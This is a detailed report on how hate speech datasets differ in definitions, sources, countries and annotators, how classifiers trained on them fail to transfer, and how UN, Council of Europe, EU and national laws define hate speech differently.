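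Ranking tweets at random would score about 0.7%, so 9.4% is well above chance. The low share of hateful posts would lower the score even if nothing else differed. But the classifiers also confused rudeness with hate, and about a third of the 50 tweets ranked highest by the best classifier for each language or country were offensive but not hateful. These classifiers date from 2024 or earlier. The best model in Majumdar and colleagues' 2026 test did considerably better on random Bluesky posts, though under a different policy.

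Part of the gap comes from how hate speech is defined. The *HateDay* annotators counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and these made up 66% of the German hate speech. Many lists of protected characteristics leave out politics, so a classifier trained on data labeled with one of those lists would be marked wrong for not flagging these attacks, even though its training definition excludes them.

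### Platform and missing context

Twitter, now X, supplied posts for 70 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey. Facebook supplied posts for 15, news comment sections for 13, YouTube for 11 and Reddit for 10. Only two datasets had Instagram posts, probably because those posts depend on images.

A platform's harmless posts can distort a classifier as much as its harmful ones. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, sorted 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages by topic. More than half (54%) were about Wikipedia itself, including its sources, page formatting and deleted articles, and few of these were toxic. When the researchers trained a classifier on those topics alone, it marked many harmless tweets as toxic because it had learned to associate normal comments with editing an encyclopedia.

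Most datasets also separate a post from its context. Tonneau and colleagues cite the reply "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which may be hateful, but nobody can tell without the tweet it answers. The classifiers also flagged a tweet in which a user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans", mentioning the insult without endorsing it.

Teams have different rules for posts that quote, reclaim or oppose hateful language. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compares four English datasets used to test hate speech classifiers. One excludes posts that report or reject hateful views. Another exempts quoted lyrics and words that members of a group use among themselves. A third treats counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) and reclaimed slurs as harmless, and the fourth has no stated rule. A classifier that flags every quoted slur would be wrong on some of these datasets.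 On the fourth, whether it was counted as wrong would depend on what each annotator assumed.

Annotators can also see context that the classifier won't. Waseem and Hovy's guideline let annotators label an ambiguous tweet as hate speech partly because the screen name was offensive. If a team trains a classifier on the text alone, some labels will depend on information that the classifier never receives.

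### One language, many countries

A dataset described only as "English" might contain posts from Lagos or Leeds. Whether a word is harmful depends less on the word itself than on who uses it and where. A short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain, and the Spanish verb *fregar* can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, traced where the posts in hate speech datasets come from. They collected 143 candidate datasets in eight languages from a public catalogue, an earlier survey and web searches, and kept the 75 that had documentation, fitted a broad definition of hate speech and were still available. Of these, 29 were in English, 12 were in Arabic and no other language had more than 7.

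For English, Arabic and Spanish, the team then looked up the original tweets. It identified each author's country from the tweet's location tag or, if there was none, from the place named in the author's profile. A mapping service converted these place names to countries, and the team checked some by hand and found 92% to 96% correct. It then compared the tweet authors' countries with those of three populations: Twitter users, people on Facebook and Instagram, and everyone who speaks the language.

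Most of the people who wrote the posts came from a few countries. The United States and Britain dominated the English data, Jordan the Arabic, and Chile and Spain the Spanish. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented in the English data, as were Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in the Arabic, and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in the Spanish.

The causes differed by language. Each country's share of the English datasets closely matched its share of Twitter users (a correlation of 0.99), so much of the imbalance came from the choice of platform. For Arabic the correlation was only 0.21, mainly because the creators of the largest dataset deliberately sampled users in Jordan. That is reasonable for a project about Jordan, but a team that reuses the dataset as general Arabic data will over-represent Jordanian users.

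The English figures are the least certain. The team could identify a country for only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, compared with 27% for Spanish and 52% for Arabic. Deleted tweets and users who hide their location are probably not spread evenly across countries. Still, the pattern fits what one would expect from Twitter's user base, and only very unusual missing data would reverse it.

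Tonneau and colleagues also checked whether annotators came from the same places as the posts. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets reported both origins, and these matched at least partly. None of the English datasets reported both. In one large English dataset, 48% of the crowd workers were from Venezuela, which readers could not infer from the dataset's language.

The survey found that the share of published datasets that were in English fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Wang and colleagues, who covered 36 languages and selected datasets differently, found no such decline. English is by far the most common language in both surveys.

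### The same word for different things

Suppose a team wants to combine two datasets that both have a "hate speech" label. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, collected the definitions behind six English datasets. The table applies three of these definitions to the post about not renting to a group.

| Dataset | Part of its definition of hate speech | The rental post |
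|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | A tweet that, among other tests, "criticizes a minority (without a well founded argument)" | Probably hate speech if the group is a minority |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Language "intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" members of a group, or that expresses hatred towards them | Depends on what the writer meant |
| HatEval (2019) | "any communication that disparages a person or a group" because of a characteristic such as race | Hate speech if the group is immigrants, since the guideline lists incitement to violate their rights |

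HatEval covers only immigrants and women, so its annotators would have had no reason to mark the same post about a local religious minority.

The meanings of broader terms vary even more. HatEval's "aggressive" label includes any message that legitimises discriminatory policies against immigrants, which would cover the rental post. In TRAC, a set of Facebook posts, "covert aggression" means aggression that the writer doesn't express openly, and the guideline adds little beyond examples such as satire and insincere politeness.

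Fortuna and colleagues tested the labels as well as the definitions. They converted the words in each post into numbers, with similar words getting similar numbers, then averaged the posts under each label. The sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's set were closer to the "toxic" comments from Wikipedia than to the misogynous tweets in another dataset, even though sexism and misogyny are nearly synonyms. This method picks up topic as well as meaning, so the many tweets about football commentators may have shifted the average. The result still shows that a team can't assume two labels are interchangeable just because their names have similar meanings.

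Labels can also conflict within a dataset. In the Wikipedia comments, "obscene" is supposed to be a type of "toxic", but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments marked obscene and not toxic.

Researchers also disagree about how the words relate. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 papers and found that some treat toxic speech as a type of offensive speech, while others treat offensive speech as a type of toxic speech. Wiegand used "abusive" and "offensive" as synonyms in the 2019 paper, but the year before he had helped run a competition that treated abuse as one kind of offence, alongside insults and profanity. Pachinger and colleagues took some of these relations from passing remarks, so a few of the contradictions may just be loose phrasing, though annotators work from the same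 phrasing.

Wang and colleagues think this variety is unavoidable. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's notion of an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture that emphasizes the features an observer cares about. A team that pictures hate speech as slurs will build a dataset full of slurs and overlook antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often contain none. Of the definitions in the survey, 60% specify the basis for hate, such as religion, and 36% refer to the writer's intent. Wang and colleagues conclude that teams should record their assumptions and stop looking for a complete definition.

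Fortuna and colleagues recommend that teams make their labels more uniform by reusing existing categories, justifying any new ones and arranging specific labels under general ones. Wang and colleagues are probably right that no definition will suit every purpose, but a team that wants to pool several datasets needs something closer to Fortuna and colleagues' advice. A shared structure isn't enough for pooling. Of the 54 datasets that Wang and colleagues found with labels arranged in levels, 43 begin with a yes-or-no question, but that question may be about hate in one dataset and rudeness in another.

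### Testing a classifier on another dataset

Researchers can measure the combined effect of these differences by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. Wiegand and colleagues did this with their six datasets after merging the labels into "abusive" and "not abusive". The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had an F1 of 0.80 on tweets from the same set and between 0.53 and 0.62 on the other five. Classifiers did much better when both datasets started from random samples and consisted mostly of openly abusive language. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on a set of tweets, and one trained on those tweets scored 0.85 on the comments.

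More recent work has found similar failures in other languages. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026), models trained on general harmful content were much worse at detecting misogyny than the same models trained on misogynistic posts. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) reports that Portuguese classifiers for general toxicity missed hate against minorities, and that a classifier trained on hate against minorities failed on general toxicity. The minority-targeted posts were machine-generated, so their style may partly explain these failures.

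It is harder to say how much of such a drop comes from definitions. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, 2026) trained a model on English tweets from the OLID dataset and tested it on MLMA, a dataset in English, French and Arabic. The model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts, fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. It fell further in French (0.366) and Arabic (0.254), but the drop between the English datasets was larger than the additional loss in either language. Ren and colleagues attribute the English drop mainly to different annotation standards.

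That conclusion is too strong. MLMA's posts came from searches for words about identity, so its topics differ from OLID's. Also, 88% of its English test posts are offensive, compared with about a third of OLID. A program that labeled every post offensive would score about 0.47 on MLMA, better than the trained model.

As a rough estimate from the published figures, the different balance of offensive and other posts explains about half of the drop. On OLID the model caught 67.9% of offensive posts and, judging by its overall score, correctly cleared about 90% of the others. If it kept both rates on a test set with MLMA's balance, its macro-F1 would still fall to about 0.61. Differences in definitions, topics and style must account for the rest of the drop.

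A change of topic can lower accuracy even when the definition of toxicity stays fixed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) compared online article comments that mention women with other comments, all labelled for toxicity under one scheme. Accuracy dropped by more than five percentage points in part of the group that mentions women. The researchers used a statistical test to attribute the drop to the content of the comments, and they found no evidence that the relationship between content and labels had changed. The affected comments more often discussed politics, race and identity.

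Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko provide the best evidence on definitions. They trained a classifier on the Wikipedia comments, where "toxic" means roughly that a comment would drive people out of a discussion, and tested it on tweets with narrower labels.

| Label on the tweets | Share the classifier marked toxic |
|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% |
| Hateful | 62% |
| Racist | 35% |
| Sexist | 26% |

The abusive and hateful tweets came from the same dataset, so the 32-point difference between them can't be due to the platform or the annotators. Its definition of "abusive" resembles Wikipedia's definition of "toxic", while "hateful" requires an attack based on a characteristic such as race. The racist and sexist tweets came from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which has unusual topics and authors, so those two figures reflect several causes.

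The researchers then removed the harmless Wikipedia-specific comments from the training data. This improved the results for every label, but only by one to five points. Topics specific to Wikipedia were therefore a small part of the problem, though other differences in topic remained.

Even the comparison between abusive and hateful tweets doesn't completely isolate the effect of the definition, because tweets that meet different definitions also differ in language. In both groups, the classifier caught at least 99% of the tweets assigned to a topic made up of swear words. It had trouble with hateful tweets in milder language, which a definition of general abuse is less likely to include. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites a related finding that language models represent openly hateful posts as distinct from harmless ones but place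 implied hate among the harmless posts.

The evidence suggests that both causes are substantial, but it doesn't support assigning a general percentage to either. In a cleaner test, annotators would label the same posts under two definitions, as teams do when they relabel an old dataset. Any systematic change beyond ordinary annotator noise would then come from the definition.

### Auditing a dataset

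Before using a dataset, a team can check its documentation for seven things. Fortuna and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish much of this information. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2022) offer a fuller framework for comparing abusive-language datasets.

| Item | What to look for | What a gap would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The full guideline, including which groups it covers and how it treats quotations, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs | The label may not match the team's policy. Relabel a sample before using the rest. |
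| Source | The platform, the dates and the type of text | The classifier may depend on one site's topics or on old events. Test it on current posts from the platform it will serve. |
| Sampling method | Search terms, chosen pages or users, the share of harmful posts and the number of posts per author | The classifier may have learned the search terms or one author's style, and its score may not hold for ordinary traffic. |
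| Countries | Where the posts' authors live | English data probably come mostly from the United States and Britain. Expect missed slurs and false alarms elsewhere. |
| Annotators | How many there were, where they came from and what training they had | Nobody can tell whether they understood local references or whose views the labels reflect. |
| Context shown | Whether annotators saw the thread, image and author, and whether the released data include them | Annotators may have guessed, or used information that the classifier won't have. |
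| Aggregation rule | How the team combined labels, whether it discarded disputed posts and whether individual labels are available | A narrow majority looks the same as a unanimous one. Without the disputed posts, a test set is too easy. |

Good documentation alone doesn't ensure that people notice problems in a dataset. Waseem and Hovy described their methods unusually well, which let Wiegand and colleagues trace the football problem, but many teams used the tweets for years without noticing it.

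A team should therefore also list the words most strongly associated with the harmful label. In a dataset that began with random tweets, Wiegand and colleagues found that the top ten were all insults and swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's set, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". A team can fix this fairly cheaply by adding random posts that contain the suspicious words, since most of those posts will be harmless, and by limiting the number of posts from any one author. For a new dataset, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko suggest sorting the posts by topic before annotation, to avoid paying people to label thousands of comments about page formatting.

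## Choosing a definition: what international standards say and leave open

A team that can't rely on the definition behind an old dataset has to borrow another or write its own. International human rights standards are an attractive source because they don't belong to any one country or platform, but they don't supply an agreed definition. The United Nations acknowledges in *What is hate speech?* that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech and that the concept is "still under discussion". In a 2019 Global Issues interview, *13 Commitments to Tackle Hate Speech*, a UN official called the question of what is hateful "controversial and disputed".

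### The UN's working definition

The UN published a working definition of hate speech in its 2019 Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech to give its own offices a common framework. The definition, which has no legal force, covers any communication in speech, writing or behaviour that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are".

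The UN's 2020 guidance to its field offices divides the definition into three required components. The first is a communication, which can take any form, including images, cartoons, memes, gestures and symbols. The second is language that is discriminatory (biased, bigoted or intolerant) or pejorative (prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning). The third is a real or perceived "identity factor" that the language refers to. Every post is a communication, so in practice the label depends on the other two components.

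The UN definition's list of identity factors is open-ended. It names religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, and the United Nations adds language, economic or social origin, disability, health status and sexual orientation, "among many others". The post about not renting to a group is hate speech if the group is a nationality, but an annotator can't tell whether the students of a nearby college qualify. Political groups raise the same problem on a larger scale. The *HateDay* annotators counted attacks on them as hate speech, and a team could cite the UN definition either for doing the same or for leaving them out.

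The UN is clearer about targets, which must be people. Its definition doesn't cover statements about states, their symbols or their public officials, or about religious leaders and tenets of faith. It therefore covers a post that calls a religion's believers vermin, but not one that calls the religion false. A post that attacks a government minister for her ethnicity is harder to classify, because it concerns both an official and an identity factor. The exclusion presumably protects criticism of how officials do their jobs, so a team could reasonably label this post as hate speech, but it would have to write that rule itself.

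A short definition like this doesn't produce consistent labels by itself. CREHate's annotators read a UN definition and some examples, but the labels from the five countries still differed on many of the posts.

### Three levels

The working definition covers everything from a demeaning joke to a call for massacre. The 2020 guidance therefore sorts hate speech into three levels, which the United Nations also reproduces in a document on elections from its office in Bosnia and Herzegovina:

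- Incitement, which states must prohibit.
- Other unlawful hate speech, which states may restrict under certain conditions.
- Lawful hate speech, which states may not restrict but can answer in other ways, such as through public policy.

The conditions for the middle level come from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which protects freedom of expression. The Carter Center, which observes elections, quotes the guidance on this point. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting public order or the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

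These levels describe what a state may do about a post, not how harmful the post is. If a parliament passes a suitable law, a lawful post can move to the middle level even though its text hasn't changed. The same demeaning joke may also justify a small fine but not a prison sentence. An annotator who reads only the post therefore can't reliably choose a level, and a dataset that used these levels as labels would record annotators' guesses about the law.

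### The treaties behind the top level

Article 20(2) of the ICCPR requires states to prohibit the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred only when it amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The article doesn't mention sex, disability or sexual orientation.

The treaty leaves its main terms undefined. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), from the UN's human rights office, includes definitions that a group of experts recommended to lawmakers:

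- "Hatred" and "hostility" both mean "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards the target group.
- "Advocacy" requires an intention to promote hatred of the group publicly.
- "Incitement" means statements about a group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members.

This is far narrower than "pejorative or discriminatory language". It is also partly circular because hatred and hostility are defined the same way, so inciting hostility means promoting hatred in a way that is likely to produce hatred. The definitions come from the Camden Principles, which the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 prepared after discussions with experts, rather than from negotiations between governments.

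The top level also includes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide". *Special considerations for hate speech*, from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), traces this crime to the Genocide Convention and to the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court.

Article 4 of the UN's treaty against racial discrimination (ICERD) goes further. *General recommendation No. 35* (2013) explains how the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the treaty, interprets it. The Committee wants states to punish all dissemination of ideas of racial or ethnic superiority, whether or not anyone is likely to act on them. Its list of punishable speech also includes threats and incitement to contempt. Insults and ridicule count only when they clearly amount to incitement to hatred or discrimination. The protected grounds are race, colour, descent, and national or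 ethnic origin, so the Committee deals with attacks on a religion's followers mainly where religion and ethnicity overlap.

The Committee also recommends keeping criminal law for serious cases, which is hard to reconcile with punishing "all" dissemination. But its text is useful to teams that label violent implication, meaning threats or encouragement of violence that a post suggests without stating. The Committee recognises that incitement can be implied and that speakers use indirect language to disguise their targets.

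Many governments have limited what they accept under Article 4, which states are to carry out with "due regard" for free expression and other rights. The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*, a record of the treaty's status, lists 182 parties, 19 of which attached a reservation or declaration that qualifies the article. France reads "due regard" as releasing it from passing laws that conflict with freedom of expression. Britain undertakes to pass further laws only so far as it considers them necessary. The United States accepts no obligation to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. Australia declared when it joined in 1975 that it could not yet make all the conduct listed in the article an offence, though it intended to.

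CREHate's annotators came from three of these four countries and from Singapore and South Africa, which did not qualify Article 4. A team that serves all five countries can't present the article as a rule they have all accepted in full. The Committee routinely asks governments to withdraw such statements, and Human Rights Tracker's *CERD concluding observations 2024, paragraph 20* records one such request from 2024. States have also qualified Article 20 of the ICCPR. CCPR Centre's *List of ICCPR reservations* shows 17 states with reservations or declarations, although several of these concern only the article's first paragraph, which bans war propaganda.

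### The Rabat threshold test

The experts who recommended the definitions of hatred and incitement met in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012, after workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago. Their Rabat Plan of Action proposes a six-factor test for deciding when speech is severe enough to be a crime. The table applies the six factors to the rental post.

| Factor | What it asks | For the rental post |
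|---|---|---|
| Context | What were the social and political conditions at the time? | Were landlords in the town already turning the group away? |
| Speaker | What standing does the speaker have with this audience? | Does the writer run a landlords' association, or is the writer unknown? |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to turn the audience against the group? Negligence and recklessness are not enough. | Did the writer want landlords to act, or was this a complaint to friends? |
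| Content and form | How provocative and direct is the speech, and what style and arguments does it use? | It asks directly for exclusion but contains no insult and gives no reasons. |
| Extent | How public was it, how often did it appear, how many people did it reach, and could they act on it? | Did any landlords see it? |
| Likelihood of harm | Was there a reasonable probability that it would lead fairly directly to action against the group? The action need not have happened. | Were landlords likely to refuse tenants soon because of it? |

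Only the content row has an answer in the text of the post.

OHCHR (2022) explains in a one-page summary that speech must meet all six parts of the test to be a crime. The experts intended a high bar, but it is hard to know what counts as meeting some of the parts. A court can find that intent and likelihood were present or absent, but context and speaker are more like topics to consider. An unknown writer can start a riot, for example, and the plan doesn't specify whether low standing would defeat the charge. Two judges could apply the test carefully and still disagree, even with witnesses and evidence that annotators lack.

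The Rabat plan has influenced UN bodies more than Universal Rights Group's *The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech* suggests. That paper concludes that the plan did not change the debate about hate speech, which may be true of arguments between governments. But the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination drew on the plan within a year, and the committee's own list of factors adds that states should not punish speech defending human rights. UNHCR has turned the plan's six factors into questions for its staff, including whether the speaker used fake profiles or automated accounts. Using such accounts is a sign of both planning and scale that the 2012 plan doesn't mention.

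### The Council of Europe's graded scheme

In May 2022, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a recommendation on hate speech, CM/Rec(2022)16. *Combating Hate Speech* (2022) defines hate speech as expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people, or that denigrates them, because of a real or attributed characteristic. The listed characteristics include "race", religion, age, disability, gender identity and sexual orientation. The list begins with "such as", so other characteristics can also qualify.

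The recommendation sorts expression into three grades. Criminal law applies to the most serious hate speech, and civil or administrative law applies to less severe cases. The third grade is "offensive or harmful" expression that states can't legitimately restrict but should respond to with education or counter-speech. Authorities decide which grade applies using factors similar to the Rabat ones, along with the characteristics of the targeted group.

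This resembles the UN's three levels, but the two schemes apply the term "hate speech" differently. The UN scheme includes its lowest level in hate speech. The Council of Europe uses the term only for its two upper grades and calls the lowest offensive or harmful expression, even though its definition of hate speech includes anything that denigrates people. A team that used both schemes could give the same demeaning but lawful joke two different labels.

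The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* describes itself as non-binding guidance, and not every member state fully accepted it. Bulgaria reserved the right not to follow the chapter containing the definition, because its Constitutional Court had found the term "gender identity" incompatible with the country's legal order.

The next table shows how the four texts would probably treat some invented posts.

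| Post | UN working definition | ICCPR Article 20(2) | ICERD Article 4, as the Committee reads it | CM/Rec(2022)16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rental post, about an ethnic group | Hate speech | Covered only if the writer meant to promote hatred and discrimination was imminent | Covered if it incites discrimination, which depends on context | Hate speech, at a grade that depends on severity |
| A calm essay arguing that one race is superior | Hate speech | Covered only if it incites | Covered, unless it is legitimate academic debate | Hate speech, and possibly criminal |
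| A meme showing disabled people as vermin | Hate speech | Not covered | Not covered | Hate speech |
| A claim that a genocide never happened, with no comment on the victims | Unclear | Covered only if it incites | Covered only if it clearly incites racial violence or hatred | An example of what criminal law should address |

The texts are hardest to combine on genocide denial. The Council of Europe lists public denial of genocide as an example of criminal hate speech. The UN committee says denial should be punished only when it clearly incites, and stresses that states should not punish opinions about historical facts.

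### UNESCO and the OECD

Dataset builders also cite UNESCO (the UN's education and culture agency) and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), but neither offers a ready-made set of hate speech labels.

Under UNESCO's 2023 guidelines on governing digital platforms, platforms should assess the risks they pose to human rights, publish how they moderate content, give users ways to report posts and appeal decisions, and answer to regulators and the public. The guidelines refer to international human rights law, including the ICCPR, for which speech a platform may restrict. A team can cite them on how to document a moderation system or handle appeals, but they won't help an annotator decide how to label the rental post.

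The OECD comes closer to a taxonomy, though only for children. Its 2021 typology divides online risks into content, conduct, contact and consumer risks. Hate appears in the first three because the groups depend on the child's role. A racist message can be a content risk for a child who comes across it, a conduct risk for the child who sends it and a contact risk for the child it targets. This is a sensible way to plan protection, but a text classifier couldn't learn the difference because the message is the same each time. In its separate work on terrorist and violent extremist content, the OECD asks platforms to report how they define the term instead of giving them a definition.

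### How broad should the definition be?

Supporters of a broad common definition argue that harm begins well before anyone incites a crime. ARTICLE 19's *Tackling Hate* (2022) quotes the UN Secretary-General, who said in 2019 that hate speech is itself an attack on tolerance and can "lay the foundation for violence". A monitor who waits for an imminent threat will miss the months of dehumanising jokes that preceded it. The Council of Europe considers a common understanding crucial because countries and international bodies define hate speech differently. Universal Rights Group welcomed the UN's working definition as a source of clarity after talks between governments had stalled.

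Free-expression critics reply that a word like "pejorative" is too vague to apply. The UN explains it as "prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning", which doesn't help much because each of those words requires the same judgment. Readers may disagree, for example, about whether a joke about a group's cooking is demeaning or affectionate. CDT Europe (2022), a digital rights group, raised a related concern about a proposal to make hate speech a crime across the European Union, pointing to a fragmented international framework and court decisions that sometimes contradict one another.

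Vague rules can also harm the people they are supposed to protect. The Rabat experts, in OHCHR's report, warned that broader definitions of incitement are easier to use arbitrarily. They described a widespread pattern in which real incitement goes unpunished while authorities use vague laws to persecute minorities. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination shares this concern, although it favours wider bans than Article 20 requires. ARTICLE 19's *Prohibiting incitement* therefore recommends that every incitement case pass the six-part test and that the law itself meet the conditions of legality, necessity and proportionality.

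Sap and colleagues found that some annotators were more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as toxic. A guideline that relies on the word "demeaning" provides no basis for overruling those ratings.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different consequences in mind. The UN uses its broad definition to decide what its offices should monitor and respond to, often with education or counter-speech, and a broad definition is easier to defend when the consequences for speakers are mild. The critics are mostly worried about punishment.

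A classifier can erase this distinction. Suppose a team trains one on posts labelled with the UN's working definition, and a platform then deletes everything it flags. The platform is using a definition meant for monitoring as a rule for removal, without the conditions that the UN attaches to restrictions. The critics' objection to this use is strong, even though deleting a post is milder than prosecuting its writer and a private platform may set stricter rules than a state.

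A dataset built strictly on the narrow definition in Article 20 would leave out attacks on women, gay people and disabled people, unless they also attacked a nationality, race or religion. It would also contain few positive examples, and annotators would rarely have the evidence of intent and imminence needed to identify them. For most moderation work, a broad category with a separate record of severity is better, provided the platform doesn't treat every post in the category alike.

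### What a dataset builder can use

The structure of the definitions is the most useful part to borrow. All four texts tie the harm to a characteristic of the people attacked, and the UN's explicit exclusion of religious doctrine and state institutions gives annotators a rule they can apply. The lists of characteristics are a good starting point, but they are open-ended, and the team has to turn them into a fixed list. It should decide whether political affiliation, occupation and social class count, then delete "other identity factor" and "such as" from its version.

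The Council of Europe's definition is probably the easier of the two broad definitions to turn into a guideline. "Incites", "promotes" and "justifies" describe actions an annotator can look for in a post. "Denigrates" is as vague as "pejorative" in the other definition, and both words need examples.

The texts also help somewhat with quotations and counterspeech. The Rabat plan distinguishes advocacy from merely circulating material, which supports exempting a user who repeats an insult to report it. The UN committee protects speech that defends human rights, which supports exempting replies that oppose hate. Neither text settles how to treat a reclaimed slur or a joke whose target is unclear, so the team will need its own rulings on those.

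A team should not adopt the legal levels directly as labels. A dataset can use "incitement" for posts that urge others to discrimination, hostility or violence, as long as the guideline makes clear that the label describes the text and is not a finding under Article 20. If the team wants to support later decisions about severity, it can store the facts needed to apply the Rabat factors, such as the date, the audience size and the writer's public role, where privacy rules allow. It should also name the exact text it borrowed from and list its changes, because "based on UN standards" could refer to the working definition or to Article 20, and the meme about disabled people would get opposite labels under the two.

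## Comparing national laws, regulators' categories and platform rules

Countries that accept the same treaties still prohibit different speech. The table compares five systems by whom they protect, what they prohibit, what the speaker must intend and what harm must be likely. The EU row describes *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (Council of the European Union, 2008), which sets a minimum that every member state must write into its criminal law. The other four rows each give one country's main rule on hateful speech. These countries also have separate laws on threats and harassment.

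| System | Protected groups | Prohibited act | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Framework Decision | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Publicly inciting violence or hatred | Required | None, but a country may add a condition |
| Germany, section 130 of the Criminal Code | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and "segments of the population" | Inciting hatred, calling for violent or arbitrary measures, or attacking human dignity through insults | Required | The speech must be capable of disturbing the public peace |
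| England and Wales, Public Order Act 1986 | Race (including nationality), religion, sexual orientation | For race, threatening, abusive or insulting words. For the others, only threatening words | For race, intent to stir up hatred or a likelihood of doing so. For the others, intent | None beyond the likelihood of hatred in race cases |
| United States, First Amendment case law | No particular groups | Inciting people to break the law | Required | Lawbreaking must be imminent and likely |
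| China, content provisions of 2020 | Ethnic groups, with a weaker rule for other groups and regions | Inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination, among many other things | Not mentioned | None |

Scotland has had its own law since 2024, which also protects age, disability and transgender identity.

Suppose the post about not renting to a group concerns an ethnic minority. The EU minimum covers incitement to violence or hatred but, unlike Article 20 of the ICCPR, doesn't mention discrimination, so a prosecutor would have to show that a calm sentence about housing incites hatred. In Germany the post might count as a call for "arbitrary measures", but it would also have to be capable of disturbing the public peace. In England a prosecutor would have to argue that the words are insulting, since they are neither threatening nor abusive.

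US law protects the post if the writer is only expressing an opinion. But a landlord who put the same words in a housing advert would break the Fair Housing Act, which bans adverts that exclude people by race, religion or several other characteristics. The Chinese provisions fit the post best, because they name incitement to ethnic discrimination and don't require harm.

Courts also interpret ambiguous posts differently from annotators. Germany's Constitutional Court requires judges to rule out plausible innocent readings before they convict someone for an ambiguous statement, while annotators usually pick the most likely reading. Annotators who do this would therefore label some posts "illegal in Germany" even though a German court would have to acquit the people who wrote them.

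### One EU law, many national versions

The Framework Decision gives countries considerable discretion over what to punish. They may choose to punish only speech that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. They may also limit protection for religious groups to cases where religion is a pretext for attacking a racial or ethnic group. According to its preamble, legal traditions differ so much that "full harmonisation of criminal laws is currently not possible".

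Germany used the public order option. The University of Nottingham's *Incitement*, a collection of national laws in translation, translates the condition as "in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace". But Germany still had to change its law. *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, by the German anti-discrimination organisation BUG, explains that the original wording protected only segments of the population, whereas the Framework Decision also covers attacks on individual members of a group. This difference determines whether annotators should put a post abusing one named person for their ethnicity in the same category as a post about everyone of that ethnicity.

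The Framework Decision also requires EU countries to punish genocide denial that is likely to incite violence or hatred, but it lets them exempt denial of crimes that no court has established in a final decision. Germany punishes denial of Nazi crimes whenever it is capable of disturbing the public peace, while England and the United States have no general offence of genocide denial. A post claiming that a massacre was invented could therefore need a different legal label in each country, and in some countries the annotator would first have to find out whether a court had ruled on the massacre.

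Some governments were also slow to apply the common minimum. A 2014 European Commission report found that several countries had not fully or correctly adopted all of it, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Most had laws against racist incitement, but the gaps were larger for denial.

### The attempt to widen the EU definition

The European Commission's *A more inclusive and protective Europe* (2021) proposed covering hate speech on grounds other than race and religion, and counted how many of the 27 member states already made hate speech on other grounds a crime.

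| Ground | Member states in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | 27 |
| Sexual orientation | 20 |
| Sex or gender | 17 |
| Disability | 14 |
| Age | 6 |
| Open-ended wording that could cover any group | 8 |

The figure for sex or gender is somewhat high because it includes Greece, Hungary and Sweden, which the Commission listed for gender identity but not for sex or gender. Only Austria, Belgium, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Spain appear under all four additional grounds. Bulgaria, Italy and Poland appear under none and had no open-ended wording either.

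Germany isn't listed under any of the four grounds, but it is one of the eight countries with open-ended wording, which may still protect women and gay people. A Cologne appeals court held in 2020 that women count as a segment of the population under section 130. A team that listed only the protected characteristics named in each statute would miss this.

The Commission argued that differences between national laws leave victims unevenly protected and that hateful material crosses borders easily. It wanted to add hate speech and hate crime to a list in the EU treaties that includes terrorism, human trafficking and money laundering. The EU can set common minimum definitions and penalties for crimes on that list. Adding a crime requires the European Parliament's consent and a unanimous vote of national governments in the Council. The Commission would have proposed a definition only afterwards,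 so governments had to decide whether the EU could define hate speech before they knew how it would define it.

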